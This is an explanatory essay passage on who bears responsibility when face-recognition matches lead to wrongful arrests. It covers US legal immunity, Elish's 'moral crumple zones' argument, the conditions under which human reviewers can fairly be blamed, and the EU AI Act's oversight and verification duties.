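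State agencies have more protection from lawsuits than cities do. The Supreme Court decided in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that nobody can sue a state for damages under the main federal civil rights statute. The defendant in that case was Coulson's employer, whose procedures let a reviewer approve a match without seeing the other candidates.

Even when a court finds that an officer broke the law, the officer rarely pays. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, examined civil rights cases against police in 44 large American jurisdictions. She reported in 2014 that officers had personally paid 0.02 per cent of the money plaintiffs received, and that their employers had paid nearly all of the rest. This is good for victims, since few officers could afford a $300,000 award, but it gives a detective little financial reason to be careful unless his employer disciplines him.

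Contracts can widen the accountability gap. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes a statement in Lipps's complaint that vendors warn customers not to rely on a match without other evidence. The warning is sensible, but it also gives vendors a defence when customers ignore it. The West Fargo police can likewise say that they passed on only a lead, and Fargo emphasises that other agencies conducted the searches. These statements may all be true, but they don't help Lipps recover the home and car she says she lost while in jail.

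### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. She compared that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In her account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

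One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when a valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The operators had not designed the light, yet it is easy to call their mistake operator error.

The detectives in Fargo made a similar mistake when they assumed that a match to the photograph on a card was a match to the woman in the bank. But they could have asked West Fargo which picture it had searched. Bussa also had no control over the algorithm but had plenty over the investigation, including what the prosecutor learned about the witness. Elish's argument applies better to an examiner whose supervisor expects her to clear hundreds of flags a day or shows her only one candidate to approve. If she misses a mistake, the people who designed the review deserve much of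 the blame.

Taken too far, however, her argument could leave nobody to answer for a mistake. Kylese Perryman was 19 when Minnesota police detained him for five days over a carjacking and robberies in 2021. His lawyers said work records and phone data placed him elsewhere. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) describes conflicting accounts of how the police came to suspect him. A prosecutor allegedly said the county's face-recognition analysts had identified him, but the county said the images were too unclear for a search. A detective had apparently compared the photographs himself. Perryman's lawyers could not tell who had made the mistake, or whether software had played any part in it, and had to list unnamed analysts among the defendants. If someone had signed the identification, his lawyers would have known whom to question.

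Elish objects to blaming people who lacked control, and a police force can avoid that by choosing carefully who signs. Under Detroit's rules, two commanders must approve a warrant request that follows a face search. They can send the file back, and they have more influence over training and workload than the examiner does. But adding signatures may not prevent errors, because each person may assume that the others have checked. In Williams's case, a second person approved the mistaken match.

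### When is it fair to hold someone responsible?

A person deserves blame for accepting a wrong output only if she could have found the error and rejected the output. She needs training, information and time to find the error, and the authority to reject the output without suffering for it.

Training has to cover what a match can and cannot show. Coulson had taken courses in comparing faces, but the Detroit detectives who received her report had no policy or training on how to follow it up. Reviewers also need access to the original material and the other candidates, not just the conclusion. They have to pass information on to the next person, since a prosecutor cannot discount an identification by a witness who only watched a video if the detective doesn't mention that fact.

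The time needed for a review depends on the image. Coulson said that with a poor image she would typically compare about 150 candidates. At a minute each, this takes two and a half hours. A reviewer with ten minutes could look at only ten of them, and she should say so when she signs.

Reviewers can use their authority most easily when the rules require them to refuse. Detroit's examiners must reject a request if the image is unsuitable or the crime is not serious enough. An examiner can then point to the rule instead of defending her own judgement to an impatient detective.

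Penalties for refusing are often informal. Tarrant thought police supervisors had accepted irregularities because Shinola's theft investigators were pressing for an arrest. A force that rewards examiners for the number of leads they produce creates similar pressure. It could instead record how often examiners refuse, and check a sample of both their refusals and their matches.

People also need to be able to admit a mistake. Bussa's prompt report ended the case against Williams. Detroit's threat of dismissal may deter misuse, but it could also discourage officers from reporting their own errors. Treating officers who report an error more leniently than those who hide one would reduce this risk.

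If one of these conditions is missing, much of the responsibility should move to whoever failed to provide it, usually a supervisor or the agency. An analyst who signs knowing she had no time to check still deserves some of the blame.

### The EU's AI Act

Several of these conditions are legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time, but the article does not mention it, nor does it expressly protect an overseer who rejects an output.

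Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Those in law enforcement include tools that assess:

- a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- whether someone is telling the truth, as a polygraph is meant to do
- the reliability of evidence
- the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, if the tool does not rely solely on profiling
- people's characteristics or behaviour, through profiling during an investigation or prosecution

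A separate heading covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing them with a database. This includes searching later with a still from a shop camera. Some tools fall outside the high-risk category because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but this exemption doesn't apply to tools that profile people. It is therefore unclear whether software that ranks documents or drafts a statement counts as high-risk.

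An extra safeguard for remote biometric identification bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But national or EU law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this requirement on the ground that it is disproportionate, so it may not bind the police in every country.

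Even where the rule applies, its effect depends largely on how "separately" is interpreted. Two people at the Michigan State Police agreed on the match to Williams, but the second saw only the candidate the first had chosen. A European force that worked the same way could repeat the mistake and still claim to have followed the rule. Having the second reviewer check the full candidate list without knowing the first reviewer's choice would avoid this.

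Article 26 also requires police to request authorisation for a targeted search of recorded images, within 48 hours at the latest. The authorisation must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. Police do not need authorisation for the first identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked directly to the offence. This exception would probably cover a search like the one for the watch thief.

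Police forces and other users must monitor how a high-risk system performs. As Afroze points out, they must also report serious incidents to its maker and the national regulator, whereas American courts examine a tool only when somebody challenges it in a particular case. These reports could reveal a fault that affects many forces, although police may leave out sensitive operational data.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The European Commission had already missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The delay gives police forces more time to prepare, but anyone they wrongly identify in the meantime will have to rely on other laws.

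Suing the software's maker may not help someone wrongly detained because of an AI error. The EU's new product liability rules will cover software sold from December 2026, but only for harm such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury and damage to property, so spending a few days in a cell would not be enough by itself. Once the AI Act's duties apply, each country can decide how far its public authorities may be fined for breaking them, so the same failure could cost a police force millions of euros in one country and nothing in another.
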